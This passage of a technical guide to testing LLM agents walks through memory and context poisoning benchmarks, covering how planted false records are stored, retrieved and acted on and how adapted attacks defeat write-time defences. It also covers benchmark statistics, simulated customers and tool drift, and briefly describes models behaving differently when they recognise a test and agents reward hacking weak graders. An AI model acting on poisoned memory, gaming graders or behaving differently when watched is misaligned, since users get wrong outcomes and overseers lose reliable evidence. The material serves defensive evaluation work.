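The link was strong for the pipeline that searched once and weak for the one that kept searching. A pipeline that can rephrase its query depends less on any single search. But LangGraph's reports were no better. They contained 49–57% of the required facts, depending on the retrieval system, compared with 45–61% for the single-query pipeline. With only 15 systems, the estimates are rough. The 95% interval around 0.29 extends from about −0.26 to 0.70.

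Scores based on relevance labels predicted which retrieval system would lead to better reports from GPT-Researcher about as well as scores based on required facts. But they barely predicted which topics would get good reports. Their correlation with the share of required facts in each topic's report was between −0.02 and 0.14, compared with 0.26 to 0.56 for α-nDCG, which is based on required facts. The gap was much smaller on a second benchmark, which has short questions that one good document can often answer in full.

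The refund agent can reword its query and call `get_policy` again, so it resembles the iterative pipeline. Its retrieval score is good for checking `get_policy` but does a poor job of predicting how many refunds will be correct.

### Two quantities called recall

Recall has a different meaning in *ANN Search* (Dimitropoulos, 2026), so the paper's finding that lowering recall from 1.0 to 0.4 barely changed a model's answers does not show that retrieval scores are irrelevant. Many search systems represent each passage and each query as a list of numbers, called a vector, and look for the passages whose vectors are nearest to the query's. Comparing the query with every passage is slow, so an approximate index skips most comparisons and may miss some of the nearest passages. Recall here is the share of the true k nearest neighbours that the index returns, which can be measured without labelling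 any passage as relevant.

In the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B received ten passages per question. To lower recall to 0.4, Dimitropoulos replaced six of the ten nearest passages with the next nearest ones. On three sets of 200 questions with human-written answers, a language model's grades for Llama's answers changed by less than 1%. On medical questions from PubMedQA, for example, the grades stayed between 8.66 and 8.73 out of 10. A measure of similarity to the human-written answers varied more, by up to 5.1%.

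One index can have higher nearest-neighbour recall than another but lower recall against the label. Suppose one policy passage answers the customer's question and exact search ranks it fifth. An index that returns the first four passages and the sixth has a nearest-neighbour recall of 0.8, but its recall against the label is 0. An index that returns the needed passage, one other of the five nearest and three lower-ranked passages has a nearest-neighbour recall of 0.4, but its recall against the label is 1.

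Dimitropoulos's result is a good reason not to use a slower index just to reproduce exact search. It doesn't show that an agent can do without the passage that contains the answer. The experiment also stopped at a recall of 0.4 and used replacements that were almost as close to the query as the originals. In a policy library, close neighbours can contradict each other. "Opened headphones: no refund" and "Faulty headphones: full refund" share most of their words, but swapping one for the other would change the decision.

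### What happens when a false passage ranks first

Suppose a customer asks about faulty headphones, and the library's two relevant passages rank first and second. Someone then adds a passage that falsely claims the shop has stopped refunding headphones. The false passage now ranks first, and the original two rank second and third.

| Situation | Recall at 5 | nDCG at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the false passage | 1 | 1 |
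| After, with the false passage labelled irrelevant | 1 | 0.69 |
| After, with the false passage labelled relevant | 1 | 1 |

Recall doesn't change because both good passages are still in the top five. In the second row, DCG falls from 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 to 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13, and 1.13 / 1.63 is 0.69. In the third row, a judge of topical relevance has accepted the false passage because it is about refunds for headphones. The first three passages then all count as "relevant", so the ranking is scored as perfect.

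A relevance label therefore doesn't show whether a passage is true. Even the drop to 0.69 is ambiguous, since a harmless passage about kettle warranties at rank 1 would produce the same score. Testers need to label false or outdated passages separately and count the questions for which such a passage reaches the context. For a policy library, a rule can do much of this labelling and counting by comparing each retrieved passage with the approved version of the policy.

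A retrieval evaluation only tests the passages that are in the library at the time. If the library has no false passages, the evaluation can't show what the agent would do with one, so a tester has to add some on purpose.

### The path of a false note

In context poisoning, someone may plant false content in a document, web page, tool result or message. The agent may also produce false content itself by misreading a conversation, guessing, or storing its own mistake. The refund agent's note about headphones has elements of both, because a customer repeated a rumour and the agent stored it as a fact.

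Whatever its origin, the note has to pass through the same four stages before it harms a later customer.

| Stage | What happens to the note | Test that can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent or a memory program decides to keep the remark | A comparison of what the agent submits to memory with what the customer said |
| Storage | The memory system rewrites it, merges it with other notes, or drops it | An inspection of the memory after processing, and again several conversations later |
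| Retrieval | A later request brings the note back into the context | A log of everything the harness adds to the context |
| Use | The agent refuses a valid refund because of it | Matched runs with and without the note, graded by the end state |

The probability of harm is the product of three conditional probabilities, with writing and storage combined:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | retrieved)

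A test that stops after the first conversation can show only whether the note is written and stored, while one that inserts the note directly into the context shows only whether the agent uses it. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure several stages, and their results show that a high rate at one stage is a poor predictor of the rate at the next.

### Evidence on writing and storage

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. A user gives an assistant a document that contains hostile text, the assistant stores a false memory about the user, and the memory affects a later conversation that doesn't include the document. They paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories to make 700 test cases. The memory was meant to change what the assistant said in 500 cases and how it used tools in the other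 200.

The storage rate depended on the model and on how memories were saved. When the model selected what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories meant to change its replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. When a separate program selected what to save from the conversation, the rates were 75.0% and 13.6%. GPT-5.5's rate also fell when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it the document format and memory tools of other providers. Teams should therefore test a model with the harness and memory they will deploy.

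Defences meant to stop an agent from writing to memory need to be tested against attacks adapted to them. An optimized instruction not to form memories from outside content reduced Kimi K2.6's storage rate to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to that instruction brought it back up to 64.6%. Testing with only the original attack would have made the defence look much better than it was.

A write-time check also has trouble with records that look harmless by themselves. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a single record states something false. At the second, several plausible records lead to a false conclusion when the agent reads them together. At the third, a record has no effect until a particular kind of request arrives. The poisoned content enters through the user, a tool result or another agent.

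Each of ten models ran every case twice, with and without the planted content. The models gave the correct response in 94% of cases on average without the planted content, and the corrupted response in 63% with it. The table shows how often they gave the corrupted response with no defence and with a check that compares each new record against the existing memory.

| Type of planted content | No defence | Consistency check before storage |
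|---|---|---|
| One directly false record | 45% | 5% |
| Several records that mislead together | 52% | 23% |
| A record that waits for a certain request | 77% | 28% |

The check worked well when the whole fault was in one record. For the refund agent, it might reject "the shop doesn't refund headphones" because that contradicts the policy. But it might well accept two separate notes, "headphones count as hygiene goods" and "hygiene goods can't be returned once opened".

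The 63% should be read with some caution because several of the planted records look like ordinary updates, such as a message that a service has moved to a new address. An agent that ignored every such message would do well on these cases but be useless in practice. A test of poisoned memory should therefore include true updates that the agent has to accept.

A text search for the original sentence can miss a false note that was stored in different words. For example, a search for "no longer refunds headphones" would miss a note that reads "headphones: final sale". *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between exact copies, rewritten versions that keep the meaning, and fragments that keep part of it, and uses a language model to recognize all three.

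### Evidence on retrieval, including linked records

MemoryDojo tracks planted content through 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In 93 sequences, all the tasks come from one domain. Another 31 mix domains, and the last 31 also mix domains but start with a memory that already holds ordinary past conversations. In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues added hostile text to one tool result in the first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. The agent started each task with a fresh context, so the text could reach later tasks only through memory.

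The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems under a simple attack on the single-domain sequences. A task counts as affected if the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

| Memory system | False content stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti (a graph of facts) | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
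| Letta (memory in layers) | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora (facts linked to full episodes) | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

Four of the systems stored the content almost every time, but they retrieved it at rates ranging from 33% to 90%. In one banking run with Graphiti, the memory held an exact copy of the hostile text, but the search returned only facts that didn't include it. A tester could have found the problem in that run by inspecting the store, but not by watching the agent's behaviour.

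Linked records create the opposite problem. When a search in Memora finds a fact, the system can follow a link and add the original episode to the context. The fact may be harmless while the episode contains the false content, so a test that examines only the primary search results could miss it. Yang and colleagues counted everything the memory system returned, including content that arrived through links. For the refund agent, the simplest approach is to save the full context just before each call to the model.

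The last two columns of the table also measure different things. Letta had about twice Graphiti's share of affected tasks but a smaller share of affected sequences, because the agent repeated the behaviour in task after task within those sequences. A team that checks only one later conversation per test could easily miss this pattern.

The ranking of the systems depends on the attack. When Yang and colleagues refined the hostile text for each memory system, the share of affected tasks rose by 2 to 31 percentage points. Letta's share rose from 15% to 46%, the highest of the five. Good results against a simple attack therefore don't show that a memory system can resist a refined one.

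The share of affected tasks also depends on how much other material is in memory. When the agent started with about 48 earlier conversations, or roughly 500 messages, the share was lower for every memory system than without that history, and with Letta it fell to zero. With Memora, 5% of later tasks were affected, but 45% of the sequences contained at least one affected task. Tests that start from an empty memory can therefore overstate how often a false note returns. Tests with a full memory need many later conversations to catch the remaining cases.

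### Evidence on use, and why the follow-up matters

A false note usually has an effect only when the next request is related to it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with 400 of their false memories, using related requests for half and unrelated requests for the rest. They placed the memories in the store directly, because some models had saved too few to give reliable figures for the later stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had stored only 15 of the memories meant to change its tool use.

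For memories meant to change the assistant's replies, the results across six models were:

| Stage | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Memory used, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Whole attack succeeds, from document to reply | 41.0–73.9% | 0–1.0% |

The figures in the last row account for the chance that the assistant stores the memory. For GPT-5.5 on related requests, multiplying the separate rates gives 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%.

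Unrelated requests usually miss the fault because the agent seldom retrieves the memory, and the model mostly ignores it when it is retrieved. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester would need 299 unrelated follow-ups at an attack success rate of 1%, but only six related ones at 41%. The difference also appeared for memories meant to change how the agent uses tools, where the whole attack succeeded in 3–66% of cases with related requests and 0–5% with unrelated ones.

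After the conversation about the headphone rumour, a follow-up about a late kettle would almost certainly pass, because the stored note is unlikely to affect the answer. The tester should read each stored note and choose a follow-up request whose answer it could change. For this note, that is a request for a refund on faulty headphones, and perhaps one for earphones or speakers.

An agent that wrongly refuses a request might have done so without the note. Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from the retrieved material and reran the same requests. 89–96% of the corrupted responses then became correct, depending on difficulty.

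Removing records one at a time can give misleading results. Let Δᵢ be the change in the response when the tester removes record i, Δⱼ the change when the tester removes record j, and Δᵢⱼ the change when both are gone. Gao and colleagues measure the interaction as

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

A change from refusal to refund scores 1, and no change scores 0. If the agent refuses only when it has read both notes about hygiene goods, removing either one restores the refund, and Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the memory has two copies of the same false note, removing one changes nothing because the other still causes the refusal, and Ω is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A tester who removed records only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither copy mattered.

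### A multi-session test with matched runs

The following test covers all four stages for the refund agent.

1. Prepare one starting state with the same orders, policies and customers for every run. Fill the memory with ordinary notes from past conversations.
2. Write two versions of the first conversation. In the poisoned version, the customer mentions having read that the shop no longer refunds headphones. In the clean version, the customer says instead where the headphones came from. Everything else is the same, so both versions give the agent something to store.
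3. Run both versions and wait until the memory system has finished its processing, which some systems do only after the conversation ends. Save a copy of each memory and look for the false claim in any wording.
4. Start new conversations from each copy. Include a related request (another customer with faulty headphones), an unrelated one (a late kettle), and one that depends on a true note, such as a customer's wish to receive replies by email. Restore the saved copy before each follow-up, so that one doesn't influence the next.
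5. Save the full context before every model call and check whether the false claim is in it.
6. Grade the end state. The customer with faulty headphones should get the refund in both versions, and the customer who prefers email should get an email.
7. If a poisoned run fails, remove the note from the context and repeat the request. If the refusal remains, look for other copies and related notes, and remove those as well.
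8. Repeat the related follow-up enough times to measure a difference, and compare the pairs as in the paired comparison of graders.

Suppose that in 14 of 40 pairs the agent wrongly refuses only in the poisoned run, and in one pair it wrongly refuses only in the clean run. The note has then raised the rate of wrong refusals by (14 − 1)/40, or 32.5 percentage points.

The request that depends on a true note keeps an agent from passing just because its memory is switched off. Such an agent would never repeat the rumour, but it would also forget the customer's wish. Similarly, when Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions against false memories, they confirmed that the assistants still saved what users directly asked them to remember.

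If the related follow-up passes, a team can tell from the saved data whether the agent never stored the claim, the memory system did not retrieve it, or the model read it and followed the policy anyway. The team should delete a stored false note even when every follow-up passes, because a different request could still retrieve it and a different model could still act on it.

The test also needs a longer version in which the memory carries over from one follow-up conversation to the next. After several conversations, the tester deletes the original note and runs more conversations. If the agent still refuses, it has written the claim down again somewhere else.

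### Agents misled by their own records

This rewriting happened with all five memory systems in MemoryDojo. Yang and colleagues separated entries written or changed when the agent first encountered the hostile text from entries that acquired it later. They kept retrieved memories out of the records they submitted for storage, so the memory system couldn't copy old entries back in. The false content still spread because the agent acted on it, and the agent's messages and actions became part of the next record.

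With the simple attack, in 18–40% of the tasks where the agent retrieved false content, that content included later entries, usually together with the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement. An ordinary case history could have the same effect on the refund agent. After refusing one customer because of the rumour, the agent might store "refused headphone refund, not covered", and its next search would find that refusal as a precedent, along with the rumoured rule.

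In this benchmark, the agent's own records prolong an error that began with planted text. The errors in the other two benchmarks also begin with planted text, so none of the three measures how often an agent writes a false note after an honest conversation. The study by Noorain and colleagues comes closer to such errors because its models continued from their own wrong tool calls, but it covers single tasks and not memory that lasts between conversations.

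A team can measure these errors by running the agent through ordinary conversations with known facts and comparing each stored note with the transcript and the database. Errors include guesses stored as facts, one customer's details stored under another's name, and records of actions that never took place. For example, the agent may plan to refund a toaster, lose the connection to the payment service, and store "toaster refunded". The team then runs the same matched follow-ups from each false note. In this example, the customer writes again to ask where the money is, and the test checks whether the agent looks up the payment or relies on its note.

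## Benchmark sets and conditions that change after testing

Unit tests, composition tests and memory tests check for faults that somebody suspected. A team that replaces the model behind the refund agent also needs to know whether anything else has become worse. A benchmark set helps the team find out because it tests the whole agent.

A broad loss of ability is easy to detect. A fall from 90% to 70% success on 100 tasks, for example, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Small losses take many more runs to detect. A team needs just over 1,000 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 92%.

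Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because only the tasks with different results matter. Suppose the old version alone solves eight tasks and the new version alone solves two. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved any of these ten tasks, and a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time. The drop of six tasks could therefore be chance. The eight lost runs are still worth reading. If all of them involve vouchers, the team has good reason to investigate a regression there, even though the total could not establish one.

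### Results by kind of task

An average can hide a complete failure on one kind of task. In *GAIA2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. The clock keeps running while the model computes a response, and messages can arrive in the meantime. The table shows the success rates of two of the models they tested.

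| Kind of task | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 79.6% | 60.6% |
| Carrying out a series of changes | 69.2% | 62.1% |
| Asking about ambiguous requests | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Adapting to new events | 40.4% | 42.1% |
| Coping with tool errors and distractions | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| Working through other agents | 17.9% | 32.5% |
| Acting on time | 0.0% | 8.5% |
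| *Average of the seven* | 42.1% | 37.8% |

GPT-5 (high) has the best average of the models tested, but it completed none of the timed tasks. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was generating text, its score on these tasks rose to 34.4%, so slowness caused much of the failure. The average gives all seven kinds of task equal weight, which is unlikely to match the mix any particular user asks for.

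Results by kind still don't show how the agent fails. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, points out that a score of 75% doesn't show whether the failures are random, systematic, recoverable or catastrophic. Roig read 900 traces from a benchmark made by his company, Kamiwaza, and found that models repeatedly replaced something they could not find with a plausible alternative. A refund agent that refunds a similar order when it can't find the right one is more dangerous than one that stops with an error, but the score counts each as one failure.

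### Repeated runs and intervals

A benchmark score is an estimate, and it varies with the choice of tasks and with chance in each run. If a set has n tasks and the agent attempts each one r times, the variance of the score is

Var(score) = V / n + U / (n · r)

where V is the variance in difficulty between tasks (more precisely, in the agent's probability of success) and U the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. To reduce the first, a team needs more tasks.

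Reported margins of error often omit this distinction. Froger and colleagues ran 160 scenarios with tool errors and distractions three times each, and report a score of 35.4% for GPT-5 (high), with a standard error of 2.2 points. That standard error treats all 480 runs as independent. If every scenario had ended the same way all three times, there would be only 160 independent results and the standard error would be 3.8 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two. They also report ±0.0 for the score of zero on timed tasks, but their formula gives zero whenever every run fails.

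An exact binomial interval avoids that problem. The 95% interval leaves out the true rates under which a count as high as the observed one, or as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. For 95 successes in 100 independent runs, it extends from 89% to 98%. If there were no failures in 100 runs, the upper limit for the failure rate p is the solution of

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025

which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or about 3.6%. At 10,000 refunds a month, that would still allow 360 failures. The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble those in the set, so failures of a kind nobody has seen need a separate estimate.

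Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how often they complete the same task eight times in a row. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and runs are independent, the probability that it completes a given task eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Another agent might always complete nine tasks out of ten and never complete the tenth. It also averages 90%, but it would complete 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. For eight customers picked at random, the probability of eight successes is 43% with either agent.

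For critical uses, *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) favours measuring whether an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. This measure distinguishes an agent that is unreliable on every task from one that consistently fails certain tasks. The first might improve with an added check or a retry. The second lacks some ability or piece of information, so retrying won't help.

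### The refund agent and its missing requests

The refund agent succeeds on 95% of requests about one item and 60% of requests about several. Its benchmark set contains only single-item requests and so reports 95%. In live traffic, 60% of requests are about several items. If wₖ is the share of kind k in live traffic and sₖ the agent's success rate on it, the live success rate is

S = Σₖ wₖ sₖ = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.74

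Even if each task in the set is realistic and correctly graded, running the set a hundred times would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

A team can use the same formula to correct the score from a benchmark set that has the right kinds of task in the wrong proportions. The team multiplies each kind's success rate by its share of live traffic instead of its share of the set.

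| Tasks in the set | Reported score | Estimate for live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 40 single-item, 60 multi-item | 74% | 74% |
| 80 single-item, 20 multi-item | 88% | 74% |
| 100 single-item | 95% | Anywhere from 38% to 98% |

In the last row, the success rate on multi-item requests could be anything from 0 to 100%, and reweighting can't fill that gap. Reweighting also makes the estimate in the second row less precise. The 60% comes from 12 successes in 20 tasks, and its interval extends from 36% to 81%. Even if the single-item rate were known exactly, the estimate for live traffic could be anything from about 60% to 87%. More multi-item tasks would narrow this range, but more single-item tasks would hardly affect it.

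The categories can also be too broad. If every multi-item task in the set involves two items but live customers often list five, the set doesn't test those longer requests even though it has a category for them. To find such gaps, a team can sample live requests, group them by what customers ask for and look for groups that no task represents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* lists query clustering among the ad hoc methods practitioners use to judge whether they have tested enough.

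New kinds of request are only one way in which conditions can change. Different changes call for different tests:

| What differs from the test | Example for the refund agent | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of request | Customers ask about several items | New tasks based on sampled live requests |
| Users | Real customers leave out the order number | The same tasks with people instead of a simulator |
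| Tools or data | Prices no longer include tax | Old tasks on the new tool version, with a new task for each documented change |
| Model or harness | A new model words its tool calls differently | The whole set on the exact combination that will go live |
| Familiarity of the tasks | The model saw the public tasks in training | Newer tasks, private tasks and altered variants |
| Signs of a test | The agent is more careful with obviously invented customers | Matched tasks with and without those signs, and sampled live traces |

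### Simulated customers and real ones

Most customer service benchmarks use a language model to play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the model with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench and kept the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. With most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time.

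The simulated customers were easier to help than human ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% for people. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, whereas a person might write only that they need help with a return. If an agent never has to ask for an order number in tests, it could be bad at asking for one without anyone noticing.

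But a lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. The agent scored lower with four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' poor role-playing. One model sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Better instructions may not make a simulator realistic either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some features became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

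Changing the simulator can also change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that changed its simulator and its agent at the same time could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

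They then compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks, chosen so that there were three at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, in five simulated runs. The average with the simulator is therefore 50% by construction. With participants from the United States it was 45.2%, which looks close. To see whether the results also agreed at each level of difficulty, they calculated

E = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

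where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with the simulator at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human runs. E was 15.1 percentage points. On the tasks that never succeeded with the simulator, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those that succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it managed only 39.0% with people. These errors partly cancelled in the average.

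Some of the difference on the hardest tasks may come from how Seshadri and colleagues selected them. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task fails five times in a row 17% of the time, so some tasks probably looked impossible by chance, and the agent would have done better on them in any new set of runs. This selection effect can't explain the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of requests from speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% from speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A benchmark that simulates only one style of customer would miss these differences.

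Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same. In both studies, though, the people played roles from written instructions. A customer angry about a real broken kettle may behave differently, which only live conversations can show.

### Changed tools and data

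Some changes to a tool affect only how it is presented to the model. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested such changes on 300 tasks with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The number of tasks it solved fell by two when parameters were renamed or reordered, by four when descriptions were reworded, and by fourteen when one unneeded tool with a similar description was added. This suggests that the refund agent is worth retesting after a `get_refund_status` tool is added alongside `lookup_order`, even if the old tools are unchanged. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by only 2.5 percentage points on a second benchmark with three extra tools and more extensive changes, so stronger models may be less affected.

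A simple check of tool calls against the tool's specification can flag most of the resulting failures. Qwen3.5-9B failed 67 tasks that it had solved before the changes, 22 on the first benchmark and 45 on the second. In 65 of them, its tool call was invalid or incomplete. A sudden rise in rejected calls is therefore a useful warning in live use. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed the changes themselves and kept the meaning of every tool the same, so the results provide little evidence about changes in what a tool returns.

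Changes in meaning are harder to notice because the call still succeeds. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that needed repair after updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite. In one program, a priority that used to print as a name now printed as the number 3. In another, a more accurate sum no longer matched the totals stored in a ledger. A check with typical inputs accepted 41% of wrong repairs. Adding one input based on the change described in the release note reduced this to 6.5%.

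In that experiment, a repair was a choice among prepared pieces of code. The extra input also helped when language models wrote whole programs. Of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input, 52% were accepted without the extra input and 11% with it. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but they were harder to catch, and the extra input reduced the share accepted only from 71% to 48%.

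These are repairs to code rather than runs of a live agent, but the same gap can exist in a benchmark set. Suppose a new version of the order service returns prices without tax. If all the test orders are tax-free, the agent passes every old task but underpays customers from the first day. A task with a taxed order, written from the release note, would reveal the error. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-luna write up to three inputs per task from the release note and the visible requirements, without seeing the hidden tests. These inputs missed only 7.0% of wrong repairs, so a team can automate much of the work of writing new tests. Two weaker models did not pass the corresponding test in a later stage.

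When a tool's interface changes, the agent's memory needs an update at the same time. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such a change invalidates stored records of how to use the tool. Tests of the new version should therefore include runs that start with a copy of the live memory as well as runs that start with an empty one. Otherwise the agent may follow the new tool description correctly in the test but follow an outdated record in production.

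### A new model or harness

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports two results from the same day on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The standard harness is the same for all providers, so 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models, while 99.9% shows what this model can do with a harness suited to it. A company that uses the model in a different harness can't assume it will get either score.

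Other changes to a harness make little difference. Froger and colleagues let their agents call several tools in parallel, which saved time and tokens but did not raise scores. But when Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a check for invalid calls and a chance to repair them, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on changed tools rose from 58.0% to 80.5% on one benchmark. The only safe way to know whether a change matters is to run the benchmark set on the exact combination of model, instructions, tools and harness that customers will use.

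A new model can also make an existing agent worse, because developers have adjusted the instructions and the harness to the old one. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed a team that kept old models running beside new ones for this reason. If a team changes both the model and the harness, it should also test the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old one. Suppose the refund agent scores 90% before the change and 91% after it. The new harness might have added seven points while the new model lost six, and the team would not learn this without at least one of these extra tests.

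### Tasks that the model has seen before

A public benchmark task, or its solution, may be in a model's training data. The model can then solve the task from memory without being able to do similar work. Albayaydh and colleagues list this problem, called contamination, with weak test suites and leaked solutions as reasons to doubt reported progress.

Tasks written after a model's training avoid the problem of memorised answers. One of the software versions in the study by Chen and colleagues came out in October 2026, after the likely end of training for the models they used. Private tasks also help, as long as the model's provider doesn't keep the requests for training. A third option is to change the details of a task. Roig's benchmark gives each trial new file names, text and database records, so a remembered answer would be wrong. A model could still use a memorised method, since the steps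 remain the same.

A model may score lower on new tasks because the old ones contaminated its training data or because the new ones are harder. Comparing it with an older model that could not have seen either set helps separate these explanations. Suppose the older model scores 70% on the old tasks and 66% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 90% and 74%. The older model's 4-point drop is an estimate of the difference in difficulty, which leaves 12 points of the recent model's 16-point drop unexplained. Contamination is then a likely cause, although the extra difficulty might also affect the two models differently.

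The model that simulates the customer may also have seen the benchmark's tasks in training. Agents scored higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, but Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the model was more capable or because it had seen the tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also recognise that a situation is a test without having seen the task before. If it then follows instructions more carefully than usual, the benchmark results overstate how well it behaves with real customers. Altering the tasks doesn't solve this problem, because a new version can look just as artificial as the original.

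The refund agent's tests could contain many clues that they are tests, such as addresses at example.com, a shop called TestShop, orders numbered 1 to 100, and customers who politely state every detail in their first message. To find out whether these clues affect the agent's behavior, a tester can take requests from live traces, remove personal details, and prepare two versions of each. One version keeps the live wording and uses realistic records, while the other contains the clues. Everything that affects the correct result stays the same. If the agent skips the eligibility check in 12 of 100 realistic versions and 3 of 100 artificial ones, the artificial tests underestimate how often it skips the check.

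The difference wouldn't show why the agent's behavior changed. A typing error or a missing order number might make the task harder, so testers should add the clues one at a time. Traces sometimes contain a remark that the request looks like a test, which is useful evidence, but a model can react to a clue without mentioning it. Testers can also apply the same rule to sampled live traces. If it finds far more skipped checks there than in the realistic tests, the tests still differ from live use in some way.

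### Errors in the benchmark itself

An agent may also fail a task because the benchmark is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems in which tests decide whether an agent's repair is correct. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and a report by The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems in February 2026. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions, so an agent could lose many points even if all its repairs were correct. The rate can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

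Graders can also pass runs that should fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes state checks that give credit for empty or improper runs. This can easily happen when the correct action is to refuse. If a customer isn't entitled to a refund, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing would pass. A team can expose the problem by running an agent that only returns empty replies. Any task it passes needs another check, such as whether the customer received an explanation. An agent that exploits such weaknesses to raise its score is reward hacking.

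People who have used the agent often disagree with the automatic grade. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants said that 70.6% of the runs τ-bench had marked as failed were successful, and that 33% of the runs it had marked as passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either the grader or the participant may be wrong. The benchmark may not recognise a valid solution that the participant accepts, or the participant may believe an agent that falsely claims to have changed a booking. Disagreements are a good place to look for errors, but someone has to check each one against the database and the policy.

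### Monitoring live use

Only live monitoring covers the actual mix of requests, customers, tools and data. Pan and colleagues studied 20 teams with agents in use between April and November 2025. Fifteen had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. An A/B test gives two versions of the agent to randomly chosen groups of customers and compares the results, so both versions run under the same live conditions. But some customers get the worse version until the test ends.

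Live runs rarely come with a known correct result, so a person or a model has to judge them. In a survey by the same researchers, 74% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods used human review and 52% used a model as judge. Some of the interviewed teams sent an expert every output that the model judged with low confidence and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is necessary because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high, as when the step judge passed an invented subscription cancellation.

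Reviewing a sample takes time to find a fault. If a team reviews a random share f of conversations and recognises a faulty one with probability d, the expected number of faulty conversations up to the first discovery is

N = 1 / (f · d)

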